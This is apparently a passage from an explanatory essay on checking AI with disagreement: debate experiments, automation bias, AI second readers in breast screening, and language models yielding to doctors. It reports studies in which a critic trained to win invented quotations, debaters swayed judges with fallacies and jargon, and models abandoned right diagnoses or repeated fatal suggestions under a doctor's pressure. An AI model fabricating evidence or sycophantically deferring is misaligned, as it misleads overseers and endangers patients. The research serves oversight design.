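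### People as judges of a debate

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes the first experiment in which debate helped human judges on a realistic task. The debaters were also human, mostly members of a university debating team, and they argued about a story that the judge could not read. Judges chose the right one of two answers 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy. In a third of their mistakes, judges had ended the debate too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their minds.

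Those judges lacked the evidence, whereas a doctor with the patient's record open is more likely to lack expertise. Carro and colleagues tested that situation with 507 people and ten little-known topics in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. One debate was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or focused on exploratory research. Participants picked a claim, read the debate and picked again. About half started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed.

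| What people read and how they decided | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, unopposed (consultancy) | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the second row and the last two are statistically significant, but single judges started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only a little above it. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy, and with groups that small, a nine-point difference in final accuracy could be chance. There is therefore better evidence that debate moved people in the right direction than that they judged well afterwards.

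Weighted voting, which counts each person's vote in proportion to their stated confidence, did best. This makes sense because judges who were at least 75% sure after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. But Carro and colleagues calculated the votes from judgments they had already collected, so the last two rows don't independently confirm the second. Voting also magnifies people's tendency to be right or wrong. Three independent judges who are each right 45% of the time are right 43% of the time by majority vote, while three who are each right 60% of the time are right 65% of the time. Some of the 20-point gain arises because voting lowered the groups' accuracy before the debate and raised it afterwards.

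Discussing the case in small groups after the debate did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. A hospital that wants several doctors to settle a dispute would probably do better to collect their verdicts separately.

Results for AI judges were mixed. With no beliefs planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, three other large models showed no clear change, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop barely small enough to be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The comparison with people is not quite fair, because a debate gives the false claim as much space as the true one, and a judge who starts out right 85% of the time can lose more accuracy from that than one who starts at 41%. A specialist doctor might be closer to the 85% judge.

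Carro and colleagues also tested a jury of diverse judges, which other researchers had proposed as a defence against manipulation. Discussing verdicts raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven AI judges drawn from five models, but lowered it slightly when all seven judges were copies of one model. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no clear difference in either kind of panel.

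A bigger problem for premise 4 is that each side was right half the time in all these experiments, so a judge only had to do better than chance. In the earlier invented example, the primary system was right in about 91% of the 11,000 disputes. A supervisor who was right in 65% of them would make about 3,850 mistakes, compared with 1,000 for the primary system alone. A sensible supervisor would lean towards the system with the better record, but they would have to know that record, and they couldn't learn it from either side's arguments.

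### When one side argues more cleverly

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu and colleagues tested whether a debater's style can change a judge's verdict. They used four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had most often thought guilty. Each of the 369 participants read one debate, without the story, and named the culprit. In most of the debates, one debater used one of four devices: anchoring the judge on information introduced early, long speeches, fallacies or jargon. The debater using the device was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

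The devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the separate devices ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the device had swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the side using it and none against, so everyday rhetoric may well have less effect. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, and being persuaded by a reason isn't a bias.

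Only 30% of people correctly identified which side had used a device. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the innocent suspect's accuser did. But each story had a fixed order, so the difference could just mean two of the four stories were easier. The two figures average about 52%, hardly better than guessing.

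These results are compatible with Carro and colleagues'. In their debates, both sides were the same model under the same instructions, so neither had a rhetorical advantage and the truth of the claims could influence the judge. Liu and colleagues deliberately gave one side an advantage. If a judge is right 57.6% of the time after an even debate and a rhetorical device shifts accuracy by 8.6 points, accuracy falls to 49% when only the wrong side uses it and rises to 66% when only the right side does. If both use it equally well, the effects roughly cancel. The two experiments used different tasks, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show how debate can help on average and still be open to manipulation.

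The danger is that the wrong side may systematically have the better rhetoric, even if nobody intends it. A critic trained to win will learn whatever persuades its judge, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did when it invented quotations. An operator can limit verbosity by holding both systems to the same length and format, but this would not prevent fallacies.

Directing the judge to checkable evidence might help more. Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited other reasons, such as motive. This is only a correlation, and the physical evidence may have been more decisive in some stories than in others. Still, it fits the earlier hospital example, where the critic's most useful contribution was a blood-pressure difference that the doctor could measure again.

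### Assistance that passes on the AI's errors

Arguments for competing answers can also make people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Some questions were factual, and others were about AI behaviour, such as whether a model was being deceptive or an agent's plan was unsafe. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and the study used their most common answer.

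One form of assistance comes close to what premise 5 describes. A Claude Sonnet model listed its three best answers in random order, with a short reason for each, without indicating which it ranked first. The figures in the last row are calculated from the published ones.

| Questions | People unaided | People with three candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Those Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
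| Those Sonnet got right | about 76% | about 84% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the people became much less useful as a check. Of the roughly 1,370 questions the model got wrong, they answered about 500 correctly unaided but only about 280 with assistance. Assistance helped them get about 190 more of the other questions right, but the model had already given the operator the right answer to those.

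A second method divided each question into parts and filled in the answers that a Gemini model was confident about. On questions that Gemini got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, while their overall accuracy rose to 64.5%. Shi and colleagues state that these comparisons are observational, so they don't establish that the assistance caused the drops in accuracy. But two methods built on different models showed nearly the same pattern.

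The alternatives helped surprisingly rarely. When the answer the model ranked highest was wrong but another of its three was right, only 11% of people who chose one of the three picked the right one on questions about AI deception, and 16% on questions about values. Random choice would have given about a third. The display did not show the ranking, so people must have found the highest-ranked answer, or the reason attached to it, more convincing.

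An AI's explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who saw an AI's answer were right 49.8% of the time, although they knew the AI was right about 76% of the time. They trusted the AI too little, and explanations increased their confidence without correcting this or improving their accuracy.

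On these tasks, a person who has not seen the AI's answer is a more independent check than a second AI. Shi and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.41 between people and a model, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. The ImageNet pair had a correlation of 0.66 on the same scale. A referee who always picked the right answer when either party had it would reach about 78 to 79% accuracy with a person and a model, and 75% with the two models.

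But no such referee exists. In 260 configurations, Shi and colleagues tried rules for choosing between the person's answer and the model's, mostly based on how confident each was. Even the best rule in each configuration was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two alone. Deciding which party to believe is much harder than detecting that they disagree, and premise 4 leaves that decision to the supervisor.

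### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. People may act on a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) applies the idea to medicine, predicting that when an AI system leaves out a finding, the clinician will not find it independently. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives uncritical deference as an example of the most dangerous kind of failure, because the human then makes the same errors as the machine. In an arguing machines system, a supervisor who always sides with the primary gets the same disputes wrong as the primary does, so the check achieves nothing.

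Good systems make this worse. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) recounts Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that automation leaves people with the work they are least suited to, watching a system that usually works and stepping in when it fails in an unfamiliar way. Part of the problem is what psychologists call the vigilance decrement. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), people who watch for a signal detect it less often as it becomes rarer and as the watch goes on. Naito adds that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them.

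Arguing machines ease the problem in one respect, because the supervisor no longer has to watch everything. In the invented example, the primary is wrong in one case in 1,000 but in about one dispute in 11. If the developers cut the primary's error rate to a tenth and left the secondary unchanged, a million cases would produce about 10,100 disputes, nearly as many as before, but the primary would be wrong in only about 100 of them. Someone who settled ten disputes a day would see a mistake by the primary once every ten working days, on average. That person would have to be right in more than 99% of disputes to reduce errors at all.

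Under those conditions, a supervisor can reasonably side with the primary system without looking, since doing so is right 99% of the time. An organisation that scores its supervisors on accuracy would reward this behaviour.

Seeing a failure makes people more alert, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that gave no outward sign. Participants fixed 12 of 24 of these defects when the defective task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, so the evidence is at best suggestive. Participants who had missed a defect were often highly confident, and seeing the outcome of the previous round did not correct this. An operator could mix in planted disputes with known answers to keep supervisors alert, but would need a great many if the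 effect fades after a single task.

The time a reviewer has for each case also matters. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. At ten minutes each, 11,000 disputes would take about 1,830 hours, or roughly one person's working year. If a hospital gives that person half that time, it will probably get more approvals and fewer corrections.

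### Showing people that another system disagrees

A dissenting opinion is an imperfect cure for automation bias because it makes people follow the AI less, including when the AI is right.

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested this in three experiments with 428, 516 and 336 people. Participants decided whether film reviews were positive or negative, with predictions from an AI model that was right on 15 of 20. Some participants also saw a second opinion on every review. Second opinions reduced over-reliance, meaning agreement with the AI when it was wrong, and increased under-reliance, meaning disagreement with it when it was right. Overall accuracy did not change significantly in the first experiment, and in the second it fell in two of the four groups that saw second opinions. It made no clear difference whether participants believed the second opinions came from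 another person or another AI.

Lu, Wang and Yin also fitted a statistical model to individual decisions. For a typical participant and review, and a second opinion from people who usually agreed with the AI, it implies these rates of following the AI:

| | No second opinion | Second opinion disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87% | 67% |
| AI wrong | 79% | 55% |

A dissent therefore costs about 20 points of accuracy when the AI is right and gains about 24 when it is wrong. If the AI is wrong in a share *p* of the disputes, the net change is

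24 × *p* − 20 × (1 − *p*),

which is positive only when *p* is above roughly 45%. In the ImageNet experiment, the primary was wrong in 62% of disputes, and people who reacted this way would gain about 7 points from seeing the dissent. In the invented example, where it was wrong in 9%, they would lose about 16. The same reaction to the same warning can be helpful or harmful, depending on how good the primary system is.

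The participants who produced these numbers made little effort. In the first experiment, half of the participants finished in under three minutes, although each of the 20 reviews was nearly 300 words long. Most can't have read the reviews, so they must have relied heavily on the verdicts on the screen. A doctor who examined the patient after a warning would probably be better at judging whether the second system was right to disagree.

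Showing people the dissenter's reasons produces a similar trade-off. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) asked 178 people to spot fake hotel reviews. One model labelled each review and highlighted the words that supported its label. In one condition, participants also saw the opposite label from a second model, with its own highlighted words. These participants agreed with the first model's wrong labels significantly less often, and their overall accuracy did not fall significantly. People relied on wrong labels more when a single model highlighted evidence for both sides, so extra information alone doesn't explain the effect.

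The models disagreed on all 20 reviews, and the first model was wrong on 8 of them. If accuracy really stayed the same, people newly rejected as many right labels as wrong ones. With only about 45 people in each condition, a small gain or loss could have gone unnoticed. The first model's error rate on these reviews, 40%, was close to the break-even point from the film reviews, so one would expect little net change.

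Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, measured both sides of the trade-off directly. Their 348 participants predicted someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person would want a second date. They answered first, then saw predictions and reasons from one, three or five AI models, and then answered again. Each model was right 70% of the time. These are the results for panels of three when the person's first answer differed from the majority's:

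| Task | Switched to a right majority: unanimous / one dissent | Kept own right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous / one dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% / 31% | 42% / 75% |
| Dating | 59% / 37% | 32% / 65% |

When one model dissented, people were much more likely to keep a right answer but also much less likely to give up a wrong one. The cases were not random, however. They depended on how the models happened to split, and a case that splits the models may be unusual in other ways. In panels of five, advice improved people's accuracy when the split was four to one, but not when it was three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that a near-even split leaves people too uncertain to decide well, which could also apply to a dispute between one primary and one secondary system, since that is always an even split.

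Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI system that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. They chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, which meant that agreement was not evidence that the advice was right. Participants still followed the advice more when they could see that the assessments agreed, but seeing a conflict did not change their decisions. Perhaps a conflict within one system feels less like a warning than an outside objection does, because the system still gives a single recommendation.

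This is a reason for an arguing machines system not to signal when its two systems agree. A green light marked "confirmed by second system" would make a shared error look more trustworthy, and only the supervisor is in a position to catch such an error.

Researchers have looked for ways to use dissent to reduce reliance on wrong advice without also reducing reliance on right advice. One is to show a second opinion only on request. In the third experiment by Lu, Wang and Yin, giving people this option produced the same trade-off across all participants. Those who asked relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI, and people who ask may differ from people who don't. Another idea, in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), is to present the case against the AI's answer only when the user's trust is high. Mishra and colleagues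 mention a more promising result from an earlier experiment, in which inconsistencies within a single explanation reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers. Contradictions that readers can see for themselves seem to help them tell wrong answers from right ones better than knowing that another system disagrees.

### Deciding before seeing the answers

If seeing the AI's answer biases the supervisor's judgment, the arbitrator could withhold it at first. It would call the doctor to a disputed case and show both systems' answers only after the doctor had recorded a diagnosis. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this order. They also suggest testing giving people the evidence an AI has found but not its verdict, which led to more appropriate reliance in earlier research on fact-checking. Diagnosing from scratch takes longer than approving a recommendation, but with an arguing-machines check,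 doctors would do it only in disputed cases.

Recording an answer first would not fully protect the human's judgment. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants all did this, but on the income task, those who started with the right answer and then saw three models all give the wrong one kept their answer only 21% of the time.

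## Second readers in medicine

Breast screening programmes checked one judgment against another long before they had AI. In most organised European programmes, two radiologists separately read each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), and a panel settles their disagreements. The two radiologists correspond to the primary and secondary systems, and the panel to the supervisor.

In Norway, two radiologists each score each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion). If either gives a 2 or more, a panel of two or three radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that panels discussed 7.2% of examinations in 2024 and recalled 3.2% of the women. Screening found cancer in 0.63%.

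Norwegian panels also discuss cases that both radiologists found suspicious, but they never see a case that both called normal. If a woman in one of those normal cases develops symptoms of cancer before her next screening, doctors call it an interval cancer. The number of interval cancers is the closest medicine has to a count of undetected shared errors, although some tumours grow so fast that no reader could have seen them at screening.

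An AI system can replace one of the radiologists, join them as a third reader, or flag only the cases where its result differs from theirs. In each role, it adds most if it finds cancers that radiologists miss. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, ran an AI on past examinations. It gave its highest risk score to 92.7% of screen-detected cancers, but to only 40% of the 305 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares an older and a newer release of one product. The newer release gave its top score to more of the screen-detected cancers (93.5%, up from 87.1%), but to the same share of interval cancers, about 45%. An AI can therefore get better at detecting the cancers radiologists already find without detecting more of those they miss.

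### An alert against a "normal" reading

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI assessed every examination and tagged more than half, the least suspicious ones, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. Radiologists then read the images without further help. If a radiologist called an examination normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, the system displayed an alert and marked the suspect area. The radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

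In the 260,739 examinations where at least one radiologist used the AI, the alert led to these results:

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI rated the images highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Alert appeared, because the radiologist had called them normal | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Panel recalled the woman | 541 |
| Tests found cancer | 204 |

About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, and those 204 cancers were 12% of all the cancers found in this group. The other radiologist might have caught some of them anyway. Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and only later follow-up can show how many of the women in those cases had cancer.

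Eisemann and colleagues estimate that screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, a rise of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and doesn't always become dangerous. The rise in invasive cancers was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

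The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI, and they used it more often on images it had tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for the AI's maker, weighted the data to correct for this. The correction matters a good deal, because before it the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and the recall rate was clearly higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. A placebo analysis, which should show no effect if the correction works, found almost none.

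The "normal" tag might also have made radiologists less careful. Among examinations that the AI classified as normal, they found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 when at least one of them used the AI and 2.3 per 10,000 when neither did. These rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the radiologists who used the AI recalled slightly more of these women, so this is weak evidence of automation bias.

### Trials with and without an independent AI

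The largest randomised evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. The AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary double reading, and required 44% less reading work.

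*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the trial's final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That is a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women who were cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

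MASAI is good evidence for using AI in screening, but it doesn't test an independent check, because the radiologists could see the AI's marks while they read. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, two radiologists and an AI each read the images separately, and a flag from any of them sent the case to a panel. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that one radiologist and the AI together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did.

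*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same design with 15,356 German women. Screening found 115 cancers, including 10 that only the AI flagged and 13 that only radiologists flagged. Two radiologists without the AI would have found 105, and one radiologist with the AI about 110.

These counts allow a rough test of whether readers miss cancers independently. An average radiologist missed about 27 of the 115 cancers. If misses were independent, two radiologists would both have missed about 6, and a radiologist and the AI about 3. The actual numbers were 10 and about 5, so the AI's misses overlapped with a radiologist's somewhat more than by chance. The true overlap is probably larger, because the 115 include no cancers that all three readers missed.

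All nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were a slow-growing type, while four of the 13 it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. A programme that replaced a radiologist with this AI might find more cancers but still miss some of the most dangerous ones.

### What panels do with the AI's flags

A second reader's warning helps only if the panel acts on it. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (2025), Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues compared how panels treated flags from different sources. According to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, panels recalled 57.2% of women flagged by two radiologists, 14.2% of those flagged by one radiologist alone, and 4.6% of those flagged only by the AI.

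Panels recalled women flagged by the AI only a third as often as those flagged by one radiologist, yet found about twice as many cancers per flag. AuntMinnieEurope reports that 22% of the recalled women flagged by the AI had cancer, against 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist. Multiplying these percentages by the recall rates gives about 10 cancers found per 1,000 flags from the AI and 5 per 1,000 from a single radiologist. Panels would probably have found more cancers by recalling more of the women the AI flagged, but at a lower rate per recall, since they had presumably already picked the most convincing cases.

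In the Scottish GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran an AI alongside ordinary double reading for 10,889 women. They showed its result only when it recommended a recall that the human readers had not, which happened 1,345 times. Reviewers recalled 55 of these women (4.1%), and 11 had cancer. An ordinary panel had already discussed four of those 11 and decided not to recall them, and the AI's recommendation led reviewers to reverse those mistakes.

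Reviewers dismissed most of the flags quickly. They spent 30 seconds or less on 848 of them and recalled seven women from that group, three of whom had cancer. Their most common reason for dismissing a flag was that the area looked the same as on an earlier mammogram. It will take three years of follow-up to find out how many of the 1,290 dismissed flags were right.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used old examinations from two London centres, so they already had that follow-up. For 45,602 women, they replaced the second human reader's decision with that of a Google AI, and had 22 readers, working in pairs, decide the cases that needed a panel. The table gives the share of cancers that at least one reader flagged, and the share that the panel then recalled.

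| When doctors originally found the cancer | Two humans: flagged / recalled | Human and AI: flagged / recalled |
|---|---|---|
| At this screening (352) | 100% / 92.6% | 99.1% / 92.3% |
| Between screenings (136) | 15.4% / 5.9% | 32.4% / 8.8% |
| At the next screening (235) | 12.8% / 5.5% | 34.0% / 8.1% |

With the AI as second reader, more than twice as many of the later cancers reached the panel as with a second human. The panel then dismissed about three-quarters of them, which removed most of the AI's advantage.

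The panels had reasons to be strict. By the published rates, panels in the AI arm dismissed roughly 3,900 false alarms and 117 cancers, or about 33 false alarms for each cancer. The AI had correctly called for a recall in 93 of those cancer cases, and Warren and colleagues could check the locations it had marked in 84 of them. It had marked only the cancer in 24 cases, the cancer and other places in 20, and one cancer but not another in four. In the remaining 36, it had not correctly marked the cancer, so a panel that checked the places it had marked would have found no good reason to recall the woman, although recalling her was the right decision.

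An argued check combines a disagreement with evidence for it. The AI's disagreement was correct in all 93 cases, but in at least 36 the evidence it offered was wrong. Better explanations would help panels accept more of the flags that have sound evidence, but they can't help when the AI is right to disagree and has no sound explanation.

### Telling the second reader who read first

Panels might distrust the AI's flags because of what the flags show or because an AI made them. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the marks in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw the first reader's marks and could accept them, dismiss them or add their own. The first reader was randomly either an AI or one of five other radiologists, and the second readers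 learned which in only half of the cases.

Final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first (80.8% correct, against 85.0% when a human did), because it flagged many more healthy breasts. But second readers were more critical of the AI's readings than of a human's. When Sossavi and colleagues compared first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI as after a human, mainly because second readers removed more of the AI's false alarms. Knowing whether the first reader was an AI or a human raised the rate at which second readers corrected its errors from 13.6% to 19.1%.

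That scrutiny led second readers to dismiss 13 correct flags from the AI. The published counts include no other dismissed correct flags, which would mean that second readers never overruled a radiologist who had found a cancer.

### The work that disagreement creates

Replacing one of two human readers with an AI halves the number of human readings, but it also creates disputes. In Warren and colleagues' study, the number of panel reviews rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. The increase depended heavily on local rules. Reviews rose by 142% at the centre where panels reviewed only disagreements, and by 22% at the centre where they already reviewed every suspicious reading. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time still fell by 40%, but their counts suggest a reduction nearer to a third if, as they assume, a panel review takes five times as long as a single reading.

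Adding the AI as a third reader saves no readings. In Lehnen and colleagues' study, it raised the number of cases the panel discussed from 1,403 to 2,264, or 86 extra discussions for each extra cancer found.

Hovda and colleagues calculate that Norwegian radiologists spend 6.5 person-years a year reading mammograms, so replacing one of the two readers would save about 3.3 person-years, or only 4.5% of all the work at the breast centres. Norwegian panels review every suspicious reading, so the 22% rise at the London centre with the same rule is the better guide to the extra panel work. A rise of that size would add about 0.6 person-years. Each recall takes a radiologist about an hour, so if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra 4.6 person-years would exceed the time saved.

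One way to save more work is to let the AI act as second reader when it and the first human both see no reason for a recall, and to have a second human read the rest. In a GEMINI simulation, this found every cancer that ordinary double reading had found, with 37% less human reading. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes another approach, which relies on the AI's own uncertainty and had nearly the same recall and detection rates as two radiologists. As with the ImageNet classifiers, a good measure of confidence may make a second reader less necessary.

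The closest match to the original arguing machines would be two AI products that read every mammogram and refer only their disagreements to a radiologist. Hovda and colleagues mention having two AI models replace radiologists for examinations that look negative, but say this needs careful study. They also read the European Union's AI Act as requiring humans to oversee AI decisions in health care. Knowing each product's sensitivity would not be enough to judge such a pair, because two products that each flag 45% of interval cancers could together flag anywhere from 45% to 90%, depending on how many of the same cancers they both flag.

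### Language models that give way to the doctor

Screening programmes can keep their readers independent because each reader receives the mammogram separately. A doctor who consults a language model usually describes the case in conversation and may mention a suspected diagnosis. The model's answer then depends partly on what the doctor thought.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how a doctor's notes change the diagnoses AI models suggest, using 61 published hospital cases and 21 versions of eight models. Each model first listed possible diagnoses on its own, then listed them again after reading a doctor's notes, with instructions to do its own analysis. Expert notes, which contained the right diagnosis, raised the share of lists that included it by 20.4 percentage points on average. Notes that left it out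 lowered the share by 5.4 points, although the drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

Models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Of the steps in the misleading notes that doctors had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% in at least one of its 20 runs. Keeping only the steps that a model recommended in more than half of its runs cut the average across all models from 32.1% to 5.3% and preserved 73% of the helpful steps.

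In another test, the doctor argued against the model's diagnosis. Sometimes the doctor was right, and sometimes he or she argued for a plausible but wrong alternative.

| Model | Gave up a wrong diagnosis for the right one | Gave up a right diagnosis for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | about 26% | about 6% |
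| Qwen3 with extended reasoning | 12% | 7% |

When GPT-4o changes its answer to agree with a doctor, the doctor learns almost nothing, because the model would have done so whether the doctor was right or wrong. GPT-5 with extended reasoning is about four times as likely to accept a right argument as a wrong one, so a change in its answer is some evidence that the doctor is right. But it also rejects about three-quarters of right arguments. Lopez and colleagues call models that give way too easily conformist and those that rarely give way dogmatic.

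These are older models, but newer ones have a similar problem. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and two other models on 308 questions in the style of medical licensing exams. When Sonnet 5 was told, with no way to check, that a physician had been right and the model wrong in all nine previous cases, it gave up 11.1% of its right answers, compared with 1.6% without the claim. It also corrected 70% of its wrong answers, compared with 32% without the claim.

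Reasons had a much larger effect than status. GPT-4o abandoned 1.2% of its right answers when a physician disagreed without giving a reason, and 31.2% when the physician added a fabricated argument, which GPT-4o had written earlier on request. Genuine explanations led it to correct 93.5% of its wrong answers. A claim that the official guideline supported the model's original answer almost eliminated the effect of pressure from a group of doctors, even though nobody showed the model the guideline.

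Suppose a doctor gets 100 cases wrong, and a model working alone would repeat the mistake in 20 and give the right diagnosis in 80. Comparing their answers would expose 80 of the doctor's errors. If the model were given the doctor's argument first and switched 31% of its right answers to the doctor's wrong ones, the comparison would expose only 55. At 97%, GPT-4o's rate in the argument test, it would expose two or three. The model has the same medical knowledge in all three situations, but it repeats more of the doctor's errors after being given the doctor's argument.

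Because some models tend to agree with the doctor, Lopez and colleagues suggest asking for the AI's diagnosis before telling it anything about the doctor's. When that isn't practical, the doctor can add a sentence admitting uncertainty. In tests with three models, adding this sentence offset most or all of the harm that misleading notes did to the list of diagnoses, while keeping the benefit of good notes.

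### Doctors who decide first

The doctor can instead defer to the AI. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using an AI to diagnose 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone, then saw the AI's answers and could revise their own. Three other junior specialists and three less experienced residents had the AI's answers from the start.

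| | Right first-choice diagnosis | Correlation with the AI's success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists who decided first | 48–56% | 0.72–0.88 |
| Specialists who saw the AI throughout | 45–60% | 0.29–0.60 |
| Residents who saw the AI throughout | 49–62% | 0.39–0.75 |

Accuracy was similar, but the doctors who decided before seeing the AI's answer ended up closer to it than those who had it from the start. If deciding first protected a person's judgment, the result should have been the opposite. Perhaps a doctor who sees a complete answer after finishing a case treats it as a correction, while one who has it from the start treats it as one more piece of information. The groups were very small and made up of different people, so individual habits could also explain the result.

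The five specialists who decided first and then revised corrected many of their own mistakes by adopting the AI's answers, but each was still slightly less accurate than the AI alone, which was right in 57.3% of cases.

Having the doctor diagnose first still has a benefit that final accuracy doesn't measure. The doctor's diagnosis is recorded before the AI can influence it, so an arbitrator can compare two independent answers and send disagreements to someone else. The disagreement would still be on record even if the first doctor later switched to the AI's answer.

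### Building a challenger into the system

A developer can also assign one agent in a diagnostic system to challenge the others' diagnosis. Like the assigned opponent described earlier, this agent objects whether or not the diagnosis is right. If models respond to another agent as they did to a doctor, Lopez and colleagues' argument test suggests when such a challenge would help.

Suppose the system's first diagnosis is right in 60 of 100 cases, and the challenger names the right alternative in a share *q* of the other 40. With GPT-5's extended-reasoning rates, the challenger would correct 40 × *q* × 0.26 diagnoses and spoil 60 × 0.06, or about 4. It would correct more than it spoiled only if *q* were above roughly 35%. With GPT-4o's rates, it would spoil 58 right diagnoses and correct at most 40 wrong ones, so it would make the system worse even if *q* were 100%.

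A high score for the whole system therefore can't show that its challenger is useful. To test that, the developer would have to run the same cases without the challenger, and count both the wrong diagnoses the challenger corrected and the right ones it overturned. A fair comparison would also give the system without a challenger the same amount of extra computation, since that alone may improve its diagnoses.

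## Aircraft and cars: disagreement when there is little time

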